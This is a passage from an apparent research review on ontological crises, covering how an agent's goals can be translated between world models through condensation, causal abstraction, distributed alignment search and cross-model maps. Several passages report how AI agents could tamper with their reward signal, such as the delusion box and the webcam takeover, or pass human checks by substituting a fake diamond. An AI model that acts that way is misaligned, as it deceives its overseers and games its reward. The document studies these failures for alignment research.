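| Words 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Words 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| All three | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Tagging the topic with all three words reaches the minimum for every set of questions, which makes it a *perfect condensation*. According to *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026), this requires that each variable a concept is tagged with be enough on its own to determine the concept. Here each word reveals the topic. If one word were on both lists, it wouldn't always reveal the topic, and the condensation would no longer be perfect. The concepts must also depend on one another only through concepts with more tags.

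The agreement theorem applies to two perfect condensations of the same variables. For any set of tags, the collection of all concepts with at least those tags in one model determines the same collection in the other, and vice versa. An approximate version covers imperfect condensations, but allows for information that has leaked into neighbouring concepts.

Natural latents are a special case of condensations. Gillen and Chiang turn a natural latent into a condensation by tagging it with every observable and tagging each observable only with itself. The agreement theorem then implies that two natural latents determine each other. Conversely, all the shared concepts of a good condensation together form a weaker kind of natural latent, which one can recover from all the observables but one.

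An agent could use condensation to translate a goal with several parts, such as keeping each room in a building comfortable while limiting the building's total energy use. Demski suggests treating the variables as questions of interest and not only as raw observations, so the agent could choose the questions its utility function depends on. But both models have to be good condensations, whereas Wentworth and Lorell's theorem applies to any new latent variable that is a mediator, however badly organised. An agent that chose its new model for its predictions can't be sure that the model is a good condensation. Demski also warns that some data have no condensation that is even close to perfect, and that the theory doesn't account for how much computation is needed.

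In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat proposes looser conditions. Each variable must depend on only a few concepts, a large enough sample of a concept's variables must determine that concept, and concepts must be nearly independent apart from what they share with broader ones. If the concepts in both models also have clearly different sets of tags, each concept in one model should match one concept in the other. Even without this last condition, each concept in one model should be determined by a small group of concepts in the other. Eisenstat outlines these results without full proofs.

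A small group is enough for translating a utility function, since g can take several inputs. But ordinary scenes may not meet even the looser conditions. A picture of a tree might have one concept for its overall shape and others for its branches. Someone who never looks at a large branch won't know the overall shape well, so the two kinds of concept don't separate cleanly. Eisenstat wants a theory that covers such cases and suggests random walks as a simpler test.

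Kirchner applied the cost measure to features from small language models. The measure ranked feature-extraction methods sensibly, but Kirchner did not test whether two models that score well learn the same concepts.

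## Can such maps be found between learned models, and what does a good fit show?

In the examples so far, someone has written down the states of both models. A neural network's state is a long list of numbers, called *activations*. Training determines what these numbers represent, and nobody labels them, so a designer can't look up which activations mean that a room is warm or that a diamond is in its vault. A program has to fit the map to examples instead.

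Programs can find maps between learned models, and some of these maps work well on new data. But a flexible enough map fits almost any model, including a network that has learned nothing, so a good fit means little unless we know which maps the program could produce.

### Testing a map by intervening

*Causal abstraction* is a theory of when a simple model faithfully summarises a detailed one. In work on neural networks, the detailed model is the network and the simple one is an algorithm with named variables. A map gives each variable a value for every state of the network. If the algorithm expresses an agent's old concepts and the network is the agent's new model, this map goes from new states to old ones, as φ does.

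Researchers test the map by changing a variable in the algorithm, making the corresponding change to the network's activations, and checking whether the network's resulting state translates to the algorithm's resulting state. This is the transition condition for an exact map, with interventions in place of actions.

The usual change is an *interchange intervention*. Researchers run the network on a "source" input and record some activations. They then run it on a "base" input, replace the same activations with the recorded ones, and let the run finish. In the algorithm, they copy the matching variable's value from the source run to the base run.

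Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that computes "p and q". Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are 1 for true and 0 for false, and it has two hidden units:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂.

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. The sum is 1.88 if both inputs are true and at most 1.28 otherwise, so the output is always correct.

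One possible map matches h₁ to p and h₂ to q. To test it, we use a base input where only q is true and a source input where both are true. Copying p from the source into the base makes the algorithm answer "true". Copying h₁ in the network gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network answers "false" and the map fails.

The hidden units are the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees. Rotating them back gives two coordinates, one equal to x₁ and the other to x₂. If one copies the first coordinate from the source and then converts the coordinates back to hidden-unit values, the sum is 1.88 and the network correctly outputs "true". The network has a separate variable for each input, but each variable is spread over both hidden units.

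### Distributed alignment search

For a larger network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Geiger and colleagues find it with *distributed alignment search*:

1. Choose a layer of the network and decide how many rotated coordinates to give each variable of the algorithm.
2. Run the network on a base and a source input, rotate the activations, copy one variable's coordinates from source to base, rotate back, and let the network finish.
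3. Compare its output with the algorithm's output after the matching copy, and adjust the rotation slightly to reduce the mismatch. Repeat with other inputs.

Neither the network nor the algorithm changes during the search. The score is the share of interventions after which their outputs agree. For yes-or-no outputs, guessing scores about 50%.

In the main test, a network receives four objects and outputs whether the first two and the last two are either both equal pairs or both unequal pairs. The natural algorithm has one variable for each pair. In a network with 16 hidden units per layer, the search reached 100% for this algorithm in the first layer. A brute-force search over whole-neuron alignments found none that scored above 60%, and the whole-neuron alignment closest to the fitted rotation scored 73%. A rival algorithm, which copies the first object and makes all its comparisons in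 the last step, reached only 52%. The two algorithms always give the same answers, so only the interventions could distinguish them. These figures are somewhat inflated because they are the best of three runs and were measured on the data used for fitting.

A perfect score can still be misleading. In a second experiment, the language model BERT judged whether one sentence follows from another, such as "in a car" from "in a taxi". The search found coordinates that perfectly fitted the variable "the first word entails the second". But a second rotation split these coordinates into two parts, one for the identity of each word, and this split scored up to 98%. Geiger and colleagues conclude that the network had stored the two words rather than the relation between them.

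### One network, every algorithm

Distributed alignment search considers only rotations (and reflections), but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a restriction, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that performs it. They make five assumptions:

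- The possible inputs form a list, even if it is endless, as sentences and digital images do.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one spare neuron per layer.
- The network gives the correct answer to every input.

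The theorem covers interventions that copy values which some input, or some earlier intervention of this kind, can produce.

The proof relies on possible activations far outnumbering inputs. Since no layer loses information, the activations that an input produces identify that input. A map can therefore rewrite them so that each new coordinate, by itself, encodes the input completely. Each variable of the algorithm then gets one coordinate. The coordinate identifies the input, and the input determines the variable's value, so the map can always compute that value correctly from the coordinate.

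An intervention then replaces one coordinate with its value from another input. No single input produces the resulting mixture of codes, so the map can still pair it with any unused activations. If the map pairs every such mixture with activations from which the network gives the answer the algorithm would give after the intervention, the network agrees with the algorithm everywhere.

The agreement shows nothing about how the network works, because the map contains a table of the algorithm's answers. The table may be infinite, and the coordinates need unlimited precision, so no computer could store the full map. The experiments show how much of the map a program can learn in practice.

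### Perfect scores for untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues repeated the matching-pairs experiment with small reversible neural networks in place of rotations. The score for the natural algorithm, which had fallen sharply in the third layer with rotations, was now nearly perfect in every layer. The score also exceeded 80% for networks with random weights, which had never learned the task.

A further experiment used Pythia, a family of language models, with 31 to 410 million parameters. In the task, a sentence introduces two people, one of whom gives the other something, and the model has to name the recipient. The algorithm has one variable, for the order in which the names appear. Only the two larger models learned the task, but flexible maps scored 100% on untrained models of every size. For the largest model, an eight-layer map was almost perfect at every stage of training, although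 the model only began to perform the task after about 3,000 steps. Rotations came close to a perfect score only once training was complete. The untrained models violate the theorem's fifth assumption, so the theorem does not cover these results.

In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained two networks to compute the same result by different methods, one as "(a and b) or (b and c)" and the other as "b and (a or c)". With maps limited to rotations, each network's own method scored perfectly, while the other method scored about 75% in the first network and 65% in the second. With flexible maps, both methods scored almost perfectly in both networks, so the scores no longer showed which method each network had been trained to use.

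For anyone choosing a map, the most useful result comes from testing on new names. In the main experiment, the test sentences were new but could reuse names from the training sentences. When the researchers tested with entirely different names, they found no map that worked for the untrained model. For the trained model, the flexible map remained perfect and rotations still scored fairly well. The map for the untrained model had apparently learned facts about particular names.

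### Does a rock implement every automaton?

Philosophers met a simpler version of this problem decades earlier. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for moving between them, like a traffic light that goes from red to green to amber and back. A rock warming in the sun changes physical state slightly every minute. If we label these states "red", "green", "amber", "red" and so on, the rock goes through the traffic light's cycle. Hilary Putnam and John Searle used arguments of this kind against the idea that a system computes something whenever a suitable map exists. David Chalmers answered that the system's parts must also match the machine's parts, with the same causal relations between them. The labels on the rock don't meet this standard because they describe only what happened, not what would have happened if someone had interfered.

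Causal abstraction makes this stricter standard precise, but the theorem shows that unrestricted maps can meet it. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the result. On their account, the network implements every such algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map would let someone control the network in the algorithm's terms, but most of these implementations explain nothing. A good explanation should help predict what the network will do with new inputs or after further training, which depends on how the network itself works. They cite experiments in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how language models would handle new versions of a task.

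They illustrate the difference with a circuit for the matching-pairs task. One unit records whether the first pair matches, and another computes the final answer directly from all four objects. No unit compares the second pair, but that pair matches exactly when the two units agree, so a map can recover whether it matches as long as the final answer is right. If an unfamiliar object made the circuit answer wrongly, the map would indicate a mistaken comparison of the second pair, although no part of the circuit had compared it.

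Sutter and colleagues had great difficulty finding such maps in practice, as Geiger, Harding and Icard remark, but only for some algorithms. For the algorithm that copies the first object, even flexible maps scored about 50% on new data, and they reached 99% on the training data only when there were just 1,000 examples to memorise. But it was easy to train the same kind of map to fit the natural algorithm to a network that couldn't do the task.

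To value a new state, an agent in an ontological crisis only has to read its old concepts from that state, whether or not the network uses them. It doesn't have to explain how the network works. A map for reading concepts is even easier to fit than one for intervening on them, because if a state identifies the input, any function of the input is also a function of the state. The translated utility is right if the reading is right in every state the agent might bring about. A map that has memorised particular cases may be wrong in other states, which may include the ones the agent most wants to reach.

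### What each restriction costs

Several restrictions would exclude maps that work like tables, but each has a cost.

| Restriction | What it helps to exclude | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Each variable gets its own neurons | Nearly all false matches | Misses real structure (60% where a rotation reached 100%) |
| The map is linear | The rival method in the and/or experiment | Misses concepts that a network stores in a non-linear form |
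| The map is simple | Maps that do the algorithm's work themselves | Nobody has a principled way to trade simplicity against accuracy |
| A program can learn it from few examples | Tables that need an entry for every case | May exclude a correct but intricate map, and the cut-off is arbitrary |
| It works on new data | The map for the untrained model, when the names were new | Needs correct answers for new cases, and covers only the kinds of novelty that someone tested |

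These maps are usually assumed to be linear, but the evidence for that assumption is mixed. Some small networks that repeat a sequence of symbols store each symbol as a direction and its position as a length, and no linear map can untangle this encoding. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no such case in a large pretrained language model. Linear maps can also be too flexible. Geiger and colleagues found that rotations could not raise the score on small random networks, but could on random networks with hidden layers far larger than the input.

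If an agent will plan with the translated utility function, the map's success on new data matters most, because planning leads to new states. But correct answers to test the map against are hard to get. For instance, the human simulator in the diamond vault example would pass every test that people can mark.

### Translation without a dictionary

Some evidence that such maps can be found comes from *embedding models*, which turn a text into a list of several hundred numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Two such models usually give unrelated lists for the same text. One could fit a map between the models by giving both the same texts and pairing the resulting lists. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fitted a map without any such pairs.

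Jha and colleagues gave each model a million passages that the other never saw, and trained translators in both directions through a shared intermediate space. Training rewarded translations that a second network could not distinguish from real embeddings, that came back close to the original when translated back, and that preserved how similar texts were to one another. The method resembles de Blanc's, which also fits maps in both directions together using structure alone. It is equally sensitive to its starting point, so they kept the best of several runs.

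Each translator was tested on 65,536 new texts, in batches of 8,192. The test measured how often a translated embedding was closer to the correct text's embedding in the other model than to any other in the batch. For six of the 20 combinations of source and target model, translation was almost unnecessary because the embeddings already matched. For the other 14, untranslated embeddings matched about 0% of the time, and translated ones matched 82% to 100% of the time.

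This is good evidence that structure alone can single out a map, at least for models of ordinary text. On the six-square ring, six maps fit the structure equally well. Meanings are presumably arranged less symmetrically, so only one way of mapping one model's embeddings onto the other's fits well.

Translation did not always succeed on unfamiliar text. The table shows results for one translator, which was trained on encyclopedia articles and search queries to convert embeddings from the model GTR into those of the model E5. Cosine similarity measures how closely the direction of a translated embedding matches that of E5's own embedding of the same text, and 1 is a perfect match.

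| Test texts | Average cosine similarity | Correct text is the nearest |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 0.83 | 84% |
| Tweets | 0.80 | 53% |
| Hospital records | 0.82 | 1% |

The average similarity hardly changed, so monitoring it alone would not have revealed that the translator went from usually finding the right text to almost never finding it. Hospital records are probably so similar that a small error is enough to mistake one for another. Other combinations of models did better on the hospital records, and two models that matched without translation stayed at 100%. A follow-up, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), uses linear maps for the same kind of problem.

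### Moving concepts between language models

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted maps in both directions between the activations of a smaller and a larger language model from the same family. Each map multiplies the activations by a matrix and adds a constant. They fitted the maps on pairs of activations, which they got by running both models on the same text, and used a training objective that also favored maps that undo each other.

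Each map was tested by running a text through one model up to an intermediate layer, translating the activations there, and completing the computation in the other model. The table gives the average loss in nats per word or word fragment (lower is better).

| Models | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller, then larger | Larger, then smaller | Smaller, translated up and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
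| Pythia, 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.62 |
| GPT-2, small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 3.07 |
| Gemma 2, 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.53 |

The last column shows that round trips barely hurt performance. But translating activations one way, from the smaller Gemma model to the larger, gave a loss 39% above the larger model's own. In a round trip, the other model never runs on the translated activations, so a good result shows only that they still contain the information, not that the other model can use them. The same caution applies to de Blanc's remark that mapping to the other corridor and back nearly recovers the starting square.

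A *probe* is a small classifier that reads one concept from a model's activations. Chen and colleagues trained probes on the smaller Pythia model, mapped the larger model's activations down to the smaller one, and applied the probes to the result. Averaged over eight yes-or-no tasks, the transferred probes were about as accurate as probes trained directly on the larger model. If we treat the smaller model as the old one and the larger as the new one, this is the composition U∘φ, with the probe as U and the map between activations as φ.

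They also transferred *steering vectors*, which are directions that change a model's behaviour when added to its activations. This needs a map from the old model to the new one, the opposite direction to φ. Vectors that made the smaller Gemma model answer in a particular language worked almost as well in the larger model as its own vectors for some languages and hardly at all for others, with few cases in between.

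Other groups report similarly mixed results. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) also fits such a map and uses it to carry steering vectors from a small model to a large one. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports that vectors from smaller Llama 3 models had similar effects in a larger one in most cases. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) translates concepts from a Gemma model to a Llama model, and finds that vectors computed directly in the Llama model work better than the translated ones in most settings.

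### Comparing two networks without naming the algorithm

A designer might want to know whether an old and a new model work alike before trusting any map between them. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, offer a test for this that doesn't require knowing either network's algorithm.

One test of whether two networks use the same algorithm starts by making variants of each network, altering parts that don't affect how it does the task. The test measures how close two networks are by how well a linear map can turn one's activations into the other's. If the two original networks use the same algorithm, each should be no closer to its own variants than to the other network. The score is 1 if a network's own variants are closer exactly half the time, and 0 if they are always closer.

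To check the method, Sun and Toneva devised six algorithms that decide whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once, and generated 100 networks for each. Four of the algorithms sort the list and two count its entries. Networks with the same algorithm got high scores. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and only 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the method also detected broad similarities.

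They then tested GPT-2 and Pythia models on naming the recipient of a gift. Earlier studies had found that each family solves this task in its own way, regardless of the model's size. The scores were consistent with this finding, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. There were unexplained exceptions, such as a fairly high score between one Pythia model and one GPT-2 model.

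The agreement within families is encouraging for cases where an agent's new model is a larger version of its old one. However, making the variants requires knowing which parts of a network matter for the task, and researchers had already worked that out for these models. A high score also doesn't show which activations correspond to which old concept.

### No test with an optimiser

None of these experiments carried a goal or reward from one learned world model to its replacement and then had an agent optimise it, and nobody appears to have published one that did. The transferred probes come closest, but Chen and colleagues used them only to classify existing texts, which doesn't test whether they would stay accurate under optimisation.

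Research on planning has produced similar maps. In 2020, van der Pol and colleagues trained networks to map an agent's observations to a small learned model, and penalised violations of the transition condition. The agent could then plan in the small model, but it learned that model's rewards from the environment, so no goal had to be translated.

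## Should the agent translate its old utility function at all?

A designer who doesn't trust any of these maps could try to build an agent that doesn't need one. The goal could refer only to what the agent perceives, or the agent could keep its first model permanently. The designer could also describe the goal so that the agent can find it again in any model, or have the agent learn it from people. Most of these designs still contain a map, though often a smaller one than de Blanc's.

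### A goal about perceptions

De Blanc uses AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, as his example of an agent with a goal about perceptions. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing its observations, gives shorter programs more weight, and acts to maximise the values in its reward channel.

AIXI could hardly have any other kind of goal. As Arbital explains, designers know how to read only the outputs of its programs, which are predicted observations and rewards. One of the programs may model every atom in the world, but nobody knows the model's format or where in it to look for diamonds. If a designer asked for pictures of diamonds instead, the agent could build a machine that takes over its webcam and shows it such pictures.

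De Blanc objects that such an agent may manipulate its reward signal. Ring and Orseau quantified this objection with a hypothetical "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its own observations, and *Model-based Utility Functions* sets out their argument. Let p be the agent's probability that the box exists, and let r be the average reward per step it expects to earn without the box, out of a maximum of 1. Choosing the box is worth at least p. Not choosing it is worth at most pr + (1 − p), because the agent can at best earn the full reward if there is no box. The agent therefore chooses the box once p exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is two thirds if r is 0.5. If the box exists, the agent can explore until p is close to 1.

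The paper's remedy is a goal that refers to the agent's learned model. In its example, three on–off variables follow a repeating pattern. The agent sees two of them and scores 1 whenever it correctly guesses the third. It can also overwrite its own readings, but they would then carry no information about the variables. The pattern has a 1% chance of breaking at each step, so after 70 steps it is more likely than not to have broken at least once. The agent would therefore guess worse if it overwrote its readings, and the paper proves that it won't. If the pattern never broke, an agent that had learned it could guess correctly without looking, and would have no reason to keep its readings accurate.

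This agent does have to work out which variable in its learned model is the third one, so it needs a small map.

### Staying in the first model

The agent from the first section wants diamond, can believe only in universes of classical atoms, and explains quantum experiments by positing an enormous computer. Arbital constructs this agent by restricting AIXI's hypotheses to simulated universes of classical atoms, in which every carbon atom has the type number 6. The utility function counts type-6 atoms bound to exactly four others of type 6, so it gives a number for any universe the agent can consider. A fixed rule turns simulated light falling on the webcam into predicted data. The simulated physics can also include some arbitrary patches, so that it reproduces everything the programmers had observed.

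Such an agent never has an ontological crisis, but its utility function may no longer correspond to the world as the designers intended.

Arbital shows how serious this is by comparing two agents. One can't believe in universes made of quarks. The other can, but gives all such universes the same utility, c. If quark universes have probability q, the second agent's expected utility for a plan is

(1 − q) × (expected diamond in atomic universes) + qc.

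The last term is the same for every plan, so it doesn't affect the agent's choices, and both agents behave alike. Refusing to translate is therefore equivalent to assigning the same utility to every state of the real world. If the experiments leave one chance in a trillion that the world is made of classical atoms, the agent will base all its choices on that chance, and would give up any amount of real diamond for slightly more diamond in a classical universe that almost certainly doesn't exist.

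On Dai's account, people also keep their first model, but they consult physics where everyday ideas fail. A cook who knows that heat is molecular motion still thinks "the pan is hot". People need a map only for the topics where they consult physics, so they can leave most of their concepts untranslated. For example, the everyday model has an entry for "me", and a person can be selfish just by treating that entry differently from the others. An agent with a model containing only particles would need a detailed description of itself before it could be selfish.

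The tutorial on ontology identification on LessWrong describes an engineered version of this arrangement, in which the agent's world model has several levels. A practical agent would think about wings when designing an aeroplane and about atoms when doing chemistry. If its goal refers to "diamond" at an upper level of the model, a discovery in nuclear physics changes only the link between "carbon atom" and the levels below it. The tutorial says that there was no formal theory of such models, even for an agent with unlimited computing power. Agents may need such a theory early, because they will probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before they discover new physics, and either change can break a goal written in the old representation.

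### Finding the goal again in each new model

The designer could instead write a description of the goal and have the agent search each new model for whatever fits. In the corridor, "the square where the robot sees the right end" picks out new square 5, and "the square three steps from the left end" picks out new square 4. Unlike the old utility function, a description records which square the designer meant.

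For diamond, Arbital suggests looking for things bound to four similar things. Silicon crystals also fit that description, so it needs more detail. The LessWrong version requires each thing to consist of six parts of each of three kinds (electrons, protons and neutrons). That excludes silicon, but nobody could have written it before the neutron was discovered. Taken literally, it would also reject about one in twenty atoms in a natural diamond, because the atom or one of its neighbours is carbon-13.

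*Model-based Utility Functions* acknowledges that a loose description may match several things and that a strict one may match nothing. If nothing matches, the agent may fail, or it may keep learning in case it finds a match later.

The search also needs a model that a program can read. Arbital describes a hypothetical program that predicts well by simulating a universe in which a superintelligent civilisation works out what the agent will see next. Finding diamonds in that program would require decoding the civilisation's thoughts. Arbital therefore suggests considering only causal models, which show what affects what. They can represent almost anything that other programs can, but the best causal model might itself simulate an unreadable program.

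In a causal model, a designer could define diamond as the cause of a set of labelled pictures. But each picture has many causes, as noted on LessWrong, including the light that reached the camera, the diamond, the geological pressure that formed it and the laws of physics. Adding pictures in different lighting would rule out any particular pattern of light, and adding pictures of laboratory-grown diamonds would rule out geological pressure. Still, no set of pictures can distinguish a diamond from a fake that would have looked the same in all of them, which was also the problem in the diamond vault.

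Arbital describes another difficulty, called Christiano's hack, for agents advanced enough to reason about distant superintelligences. A distant superintelligence could simulate many copies of the agent that have the same observations as the original. If the agent concludes that it is probably one of the copies, then the most probable cause of its pictures of diamonds is whatever the simulator chose.

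The agent must also have no reason to influence what the search finds. If its goal were "more of whatever I identify as diamond", it could seek out experiences that would lead it to identify gravel as diamond. Under Arbital's proposal, the agent would treat the boundaries of the category as a historical fact that its later choices can't alter.

This kind of search computes one concept from each new state, as the function g did for temperature in the section on concepts. It is still a translation map, but the designer specifies how to compute it instead of fitting it to the old model. Words like "bound" and "similar" in the description must also have a meaning in every model the agent might adopt, so the designer has to define them in terms that all the models share, such as actions, observations and causes.

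### Learning values from people

One commenter on Arbital objects that the whole problem is "an artifact of the toy example". The commenter argues that nobody should write a model by hand and point to the diamonds in it, even for an agent that only makes diamonds, so it matters little that this approach fails under new physics. In the commenter's view, serious proposals define good behaviour indirectly, in terms of what the agent perceives, and learn what words refer to, so the agent could relearn this after a change of physics. According to the commenter, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute turned to a subtler justification when pressed, but the commenter knew of no full published version of it. The commenter accepts that there is some real problem in getting agents to care about things in the world.

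*A sketch of a value learning sovereign*, a post on the Alignment Forum, helps to answer this objection by working through an indirect design. Its AI infers a person's world model, and their utility function on that model, U_H, from the person's observations and actions. The AI could then imitate the person, but this would waste its abilities. It could also search for the plan that turns out best according to the person's own model. This needs no map between the two models, and it helps with problems such as large logic puzzles, where a solution is hard to find but easy to check. But it ignores the AI's better predictions. In the vault, such an AI could choose a plan that replaces the diamond with a fake if the person's model predicted that the diamond would stay.

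To plan with its own predictions, the AI needs a utility function on its own model. The post defines one as

U_AI(ω) = E[U_H(φ(ω))],

where ω is a history of the world in the AI's model, and φ turns it into a probability distribution over histories in the person's model. This is de Blanc's translated utility applied to histories instead of states, and the post refers to de Blanc's paper for a way to find φ. Learning has replaced the hand-written utility function, but not the map. The post argues that φ would have to be very powerful and reliable, and is pessimistic about the design as a result.

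The AI could instead infer the person's values directly in terms of its own model, as common methods do. But if the person gets a calculation wrong because they don't know about quantum physics, the AI has to conclude either that they wanted the wrong answer or that they made a mistake. To recognise all mistakes of this kind, it would need to know how the person sees the world and how their goals relate to its own model, so its theory of human error would still include a map from the person's model to its own.

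In the discussion below the post, a critic argues for first working on how to infer goals from the behaviour of people who make mistakes, which is difficult even if the AI and the person share a model. A method that could infer goals despite ordinary mistakes would probably also handle mistakes caused by a wrong picture of the world. The critic doubts that such a method exists, and prefers designs that define everything in terms of human behaviour, which would also avoid the translation problem. The post's author mostly agrees that a good model of human mistakes would cover wrong ontologies, but thinks that maps would still be useful for AI systems with concrete physical tasks.

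The critics are probably right about what to build. Developers now train AI systems on people's ratings, not on a list of states with utilities. But people can rate only what they understand. Extending their ratings to states that their world model can't represent still requires some view of what those states mean in terms people understand.

### Valuing computations

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel describe an agent whose hypotheses cover both the results of computations and the state of the physical world. The set of physical states can differ between hypotheses, but the set of computations stays the same. Given a hypothesis, an operation called the *bridge transform* determines, roughly, which computations the physical universe is running. A goal about those computations keeps its meaning when the physics changes. For example, if enjoying a warm room is a computation,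 the agent could value it without comparing one theory of physics with another.

It is hard to say what it means for a universe to run a computation. If an agent is already certain that 2 + 2 = 4, every universe is consistent with that result, so every universe seems to be running the sum. The theory therefore needs an agent that is uncertain about the results of computations but doesn't give each possible result a definite probability. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses allow this by using, roughly, a set of probability distributions instead of a single one.

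The bridge transform maps each physical model to a shared list of computations, so nobody has to fit a new φ when the physics changes. The designer still has to express the goal in terms of computations, which is easier for goals about minds than for goals about diamonds. The theory also imposes *monotonicity*, which means the agent can never count it as a loss that an additional computation runs. If pain is a computation, the agent could be indifferent to it but could not prefer an otherwise identical world without it. A review posted under *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* about a year later calls this apparent conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory. The reviewer still considers the theory the best guess available, but knows of no way to resolve the conflict without accepting a strange philosophical conclusion.

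### The case for rescuing old values

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* argues that discovering what things are made of should not, by default, change what we value. Its example is people who want the world to be warm for its own sake, not just to feel warm themselves, and who then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Picturing fast particles gives them no feeling of warmth, so they may conclude that warmth is an illusion and that the universe contains nothing of what they valued.

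The reply is that they have only learned what warmth consists of. A sock is still a sock even though it is made of threads. The claim that only basic, indivisible warmth could be valuable is a value judgement, and physics does not support it. By default, if X turns out to consist of Y, we should value Y as we valued X. For warmth, this gives the translated utility U∘φ, where φ is the law connecting temperature and motion.

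Consistency alone does not require an agent to translate its old utility function. Someone who stopped caring about warmth after learning that it is the motion of particles would be consistent, as would someone who valued that motion, and neither would want to become the other. Arbital's argument is for people who are still undecided, and it relies on their finding it unattractive to end up valuing nothing, an intuition not everyone will share. Dai took nihilism more seriously, and asked whether evolution had left people any better prepared for such a crisis than the household robot that crashed.

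An artificial agent has no such intuitions unless its builders supply them. If it has only a utility function on old states, that function doesn't specify whether to translate, so the builders have to decide. Their decision is easier than the one Arbital's imagined people face, because the builders' wishes didn't change when the agent adopted quantum physics. If they wanted the room at 20 degrees before, they presumably still do.

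The default is harder to apply if the old concept covered several things or rested on a mistake. People who had valued both fireplaces and chilli peppers as "warm" would have to decide whether both kinds of warmth still counted. Another example on Arbital is people who believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and had a moral theory that caloric made warmth good. Once they learned that caloric doesn't exist, they could look for the nearest thing to it, perhaps electricity. Arbital's preferred approach is to go back to the feelings about warmth that came before the theory, and translate those.

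De Blanc's kind of map would probably not match caloric to electricity, because it compares how things behave. Caloric was supposed to flow from hot objects to cold ones and melt ice, as the energy of disordered motion does. The match with that energy would be only approximate, since people thought the total amount of caloric never changed, whereas friction produces new heat.

Going back to earlier feelings is more useful if nothing in the new model behaves like the old thing. Someone who defined goodness as what God wants and then lost their faith could look for the most godlike being that exists, but would probably do better to return to the moral feelings they had before adopting the theory. But going back can discard too much. Arbital points out that Christian belief seems to have contributed to opposition to slavery, and people who reject the theology would still want to keep the idea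 of equal rights.

An agent that has only U can't go back in this way, because U doesn't record which of its numbers came from a feeling and which from a mistaken theory. The agent would need to know its goal's history or be able to ask people about it.

People may not know the answer either. Bayesian Investor's *Ontological Crises* (2018) notes that discussions usually use examples where it seems fairly obvious how people would want to resolve the crisis, and describes a scenario where the author doesn't know. An agent that computed U∘φ automatically would get a definite answer even in that scenario, so it would need some other way to find out that its designers didn't know.
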